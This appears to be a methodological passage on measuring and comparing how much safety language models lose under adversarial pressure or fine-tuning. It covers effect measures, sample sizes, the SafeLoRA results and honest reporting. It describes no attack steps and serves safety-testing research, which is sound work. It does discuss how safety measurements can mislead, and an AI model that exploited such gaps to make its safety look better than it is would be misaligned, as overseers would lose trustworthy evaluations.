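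Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, reply that people misread odds ratios. When a risk doubles from 40% to 80%, the odds ratio is 6, which readers easily mistake for a sixfold risk. They also consider it an advantage that the risk difference and risk ratio depend on the baseline, because the baseline affects how much a change matters. If a risk rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the risk ratio and odds ratio are both about 10, and only the risk difference, 9 in a million, shows how rare the outcome still is.

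Odds ratios can also change when researchers combine groups, even if the ratio is the same in each group. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, adapted here to safety testing, a pressure raises a model's failure rate from 20% to 40% on easy prompts and from 60% to 80% on hard ones. The odds of failure grow by a factor of 2.67 on each kind of prompt. With equal numbers of both, the overall failure rate rises from 40% to 60%, and the odds grow by a factor of only 2.25. The risk difference is 20 percentage points on each kind of prompt and overall. Two benchmarks with different mixes of prompts can therefore give different losses in log-odds even if the pressure has the same effect on the odds for every prompt.

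Xiao and colleagues also dispute the evidence for portability, because Doi and colleagues had pooled trials of unrelated treatments, which could hide a relationship between baseline risk and the odds ratio for any one treatment. In nearly half of 40,243 separate meta-analyses, the rank correlation between baseline risk and the odds ratio was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and most correlations were negative. In a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) called the case for odds ratios circular, because it assumes a constant odds ratio to show that the odds ratio is portable.

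The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the meta-analyses contained only three trials, and with three to five trials, chance alone produces a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 at least a third of the time. Errors in the baseline risk also push the correlation below zero, because the baseline is part of the odds ratio. Xiao and colleagues' detailed analysis of a headache drug is more convincing, since they modelled the risks with and without the drug jointly and still found a strong negative correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk.

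Critics of the risk difference say that it varies more between studies than the two ratios do, because statistical tests reject the assumption of a constant risk difference more often than that of a constant ratio. Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, show that the tests may just be better at detecting variation in the risk difference. In one of their simulations, a treatment has no effect in one population and raises the chance of remission from 27% to 46% in another. The effect differs between the populations on every scale, but the test detects this 47% of the time with risk differences and 35% of the time with odds ratios. In other examples, the test detects variation more often with odds ratios.

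Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accept this point but say that it leaves out theoretical reasons to expect odds ratios to vary less. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that those reasons concern whether an odds ratio could be the same in every group, not whether it is. It could be, because any odds ratio is possible at any baseline, whereas a risk of 90% can't rise by 20 percentage points.

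Neither side has shown that any one measure stays constant everywhere, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that none may. They advise researchers to report the baseline risk and how the effect varies with it. A safety tester predicting how much safety a new model will lose likewise needs data from models with a range of baselines.

In medicine, best practice is to report risks in both absolute and relative terms, according to Grant. *Estimating Risk Ratios and Risk Differences*, a guide for readers of medical research, illustrates why with a treatment that raises survival from 40% to 50%. The odds of survival rise by 50%, while the probability of survival rises by 25% in relative terms and 10 percentage points in absolute terms. *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* (2012) adds that the choice between relative and absolute measures may matter most when events are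 rare, as failures are in very safe models.

### Decisions to make before testing

A tester who calculates four measures and then picks one has four chances to find a difference. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a trial in which the choice of measure changed the result. Ultrasound scans reduced the share of infants who received hip treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors strongly suspected a problem, and from 32% to 28% when the suspicion was moderate. The risk ratios for treatment didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.14), but the odds ratios and risk differences did (p < 0.001).

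White and Elbourne recommend choosing, before seeing the data, the measure that is most likely to be equal across groups if the groups respond alike, and they suggest imagining the result to do so. Suppose a vaccination campaign halves the unvaccinated share in one town, from 20% to 10%, and 80% of people in a second town are unvaccinated. If the second town has never had a campaign, the same effort might also halve its unvaccinated share, to 40%. If its residents distrust vaccines, the share might fall only to 64%, which is the same proportional drop in the odds of being unvaccinated as in the first town.

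A safety tester can do the same by estimating B's refusal rate under pressure if B were as brittle as A. That rate would be 64.3% if the pressure disables a fixed share of refusals, but about 30% if it shifts the log-odds of refusal equally on prompts of similar difficulty. A tester who can't say which is more plausible should choose the measure that fits the decision and make no claim about durability.

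The tester should also limit the number of comparisons. Eight models form 28 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two pairs will appear to differ even if all eight models are equally brittle. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) gives the example of 92 teacher-training programmes in Texas. Seven seemed to differ significantly from the average in their effect on pupils' reading scores, but after a correction for multiple comparisons only one came close to significance. Von Hippel and Schuetze recommend the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

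Registering the plan publicly lets readers see how many comparisons the tester intended to make. This matters because claims that an effect differs between groups often fail to replicate. In four large replication projects that von Hippel and Schuetze cite, only about one in five did replicate, compared with half of findings about average effects.

If the study selects models by their safety rates, the tester should also plan a second baseline run to avoid mistaking regression to the mean for a loss of safety.

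### How many prompts?

To compare two safety rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each model. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, assuming that the two sets of responses are independent. For safety rates of 99% and 99.5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 4,700. With 300 prompts, the models would average 3 failures and 1.5 failures, and the less safe model would do at least as well as the safer one about a third of the time.

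Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed to detect the difference, to about 1,600 if the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails. Harder prompts can reduce it much further. The safer model's odds of responding safely are twice the other model's. If that ratio also holds on prompts where the less safe model succeeds half the time, the safer model would succeed on 67% of them, and about 130 prompts would reveal the difference. The tester must check that the hard prompts are clearly harmful rather than ambiguous, and the test should include enough of them to keep every model below the ceiling.

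Detecting a difference between two drops takes more data than detecting either drop. The same formula applies, except that the square brackets contain p(1 − p) for all four safety rates and the denominator is the squared difference between the drops. About 160 prompts in each condition would be enough to detect A's 8-point drop or B's 15-point drop. Detecting the 7-point difference between the drops takes about 900, and a test with 300 prompts has only a 36% chance of detecting it.

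Small tests also make significant results less trustworthy. Suppose half the differences researchers test are real. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting each real difference, about 6% of significant results are false. If the chance is 18%, which von Hippel and Schuetze consider typical for studies of this kind in psychology, 22% are false.

Repeated responses to the same prompt are a partial substitute for new prompts. If a test has n prompts and k responses to each,

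variance of the safety rate = (variance between prompts) / n + (variance within prompts) / nk.

Repeating a prompt reduces only the error from random variation in the model's responses to it. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are safe and half of the variance comes from differences between prompts. A thousand responses then give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points if each comes from a different prompt, but 1.6 points if they come from 200 prompts with five responses each. The tester still needs some repeats to distinguish real changes on a prompt from chance, and should also repeat the training in a fine-tuning study.

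The tester should also use several levels of pressure, because a ranking by absolute drop can reverse between mild and severe pressure.

### False refusals and general ability

A comparison should include harmless requests, because they help distinguish a model that has started refusing fewer requests of every kind from one that can no longer recognise harm. It should also test general ability. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety measurements after fine-tuning mean little unless researchers also report what the model learned.

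Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Two studies that stop training at different points could therefore get different results for the same model. Their solution is to fine-tune for a definite purpose, such as solving maths problems, and to measure safety in the version that performs best at that task.

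If a comparison doesn't measure ability, a model can look robust because it has learned very little. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, a method designed to preserve safety, on school maths problems for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
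| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA version ranks first if a comparison measures only safety, but it gained less than 4 points in maths, compared with about 22 for the two most accurate versions. Most users would prefer the most accurate SafeLoRA version, which gave up very little accuracy and still produced fewer harmful responses than the original model.

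Loss of ability can also look like loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a smaller Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The safety judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% in the version with the best science score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting how coherent the responses are, which they measure by perplexity. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

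The results also support reporting each benchmark separately. After training on maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced fewer harmful responses than the original on one set of prompts and more on another.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the number of safe responses and the total number of responses for every model and condition. From these counts, readers can calculate all four measures, check whether the lines cross and estimate the uncertainty, none of which they can do from a percentage drop alone. Testers can publish the counts without revealing anything about prompts they want to keep private.

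The paper should give a confidence interval for the difference between the drops, not just one for each drop. When both models answer the same prompts, the paper can score each safe response as 1 and each unsafe one as 0, averaging the scores if there are several responses to a prompt. It can then subtract B's drop from A's on each prompt. The mean of these results is the difference between the drops, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

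Two drops can each be significant even when the difference between them is not. In a study of class sizes in Tennessee that von Hippel and Schuetze reanalysed, small classes significantly raised reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations among black pupils and 0.15 among white pupils, but the difference between the two gains was not significant (p = 0.12).

The paper should report the other measures after the main one. Rohrer and Arslan see little reason not to present results on every scale that researchers can justify, so that readers can use the one that suits their purpose. They also advise giving plain probabilities alongside the output of a logistic regression. Von Hippel and Schuetze note that percentage points and log-odds usually agree when all the safety rates are between about 20% and 80%. The other measures matter most when one model starts near 100% and another doesn't.

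Results for individual prompts are also worth publishing because they help show whether two models' margins are spread differently. Such a difference can distort a comparison of log-odds even when the baselines match.

### When the budget is small

Following all this advice is expensive. Testing two models at baseline and three levels of pressure, with 1,000 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and three responses to each, requires 28,800 responses. A judge must label each one, and people must check a sample of its labels. Writing hard prompts and confirming that they are harmful takes expert time, and repeating a fine-tuning run can cost more than the whole safety test.

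Several of the most valuable steps cost almost nothing: choosing the main measure in advance, publishing the counts, reporting the final failure rates and calculating the interval for the difference between drops. After that, money is best spent on enough sufficiently hard prompts, because later analysis can't recover differences that the test didn't detect. The next priorities are a second baseline run, if the study selects models by their scores, and then a small set of harmless requests.

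A study that has to be scaled down should first reduce the number of models, because a precise comparison of two models is more informative than a noisy ranking of ten. With one level of pressure, one response to each prompt and a second baseline run, the two-model study needs 7,200 responses, a quarter of the full number. It can't show how the loss grows with pressure, but it can still measure the extra failures at the level that matters to the operator. Fitting a statistical model of latent safety can wait, since it needs many more models and prompts to be reliable.

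### Two reports of the same results

Suppose a team tests models A and B on 1,000 harmful prompts. The following summary contains no false numbers:

> Model A's unsafe responses rose fivefold under pressure, while Model B's rose by half. Model A looked safer in ordinary use, but its safety training proved much more fragile.

The summary leaves out that A still failed less than a quarter as often as B under pressure. It also treats a failure ratio as evidence about training, although A's low starting failure rate would tend to produce a large ratio anyway. A better report of the same experiment would read:

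> We chose the models using an earlier test, then gave both the same 1,000 harmful prompts in ordinary conditions and at two levels of pressure. Model A responded safely to 980, 950 and 900 prompts, and Model B to 700, 640 and 550. We had chosen the absolute drop as our main measure because the operator wants to know how many extra unsafe responses to expect. Under the stronger pressure, B lost 15 points and A lost 8, a difference of 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). A also had the smaller relative loss (8% against 21%), but its failures rose by a larger factor (5.0 against 1.5) and its log-odds fell further (1.69 against 0.65). On the 200 prompts that other models had failed most often, A's rate of safe responses fell from 91% to 60% and B's from 25% to 15%. A's refusals of harmless requests fell from 30 to 16 out of 200, so part of its loss may be because it became less cautious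 generally. B's barely changed, from 8 to 7. Both models' scores on general-knowledge questions changed by less than 2 points. A was safer than B in every condition, and we recommend it for this use, but our results don't show which model's safety training is more durable.
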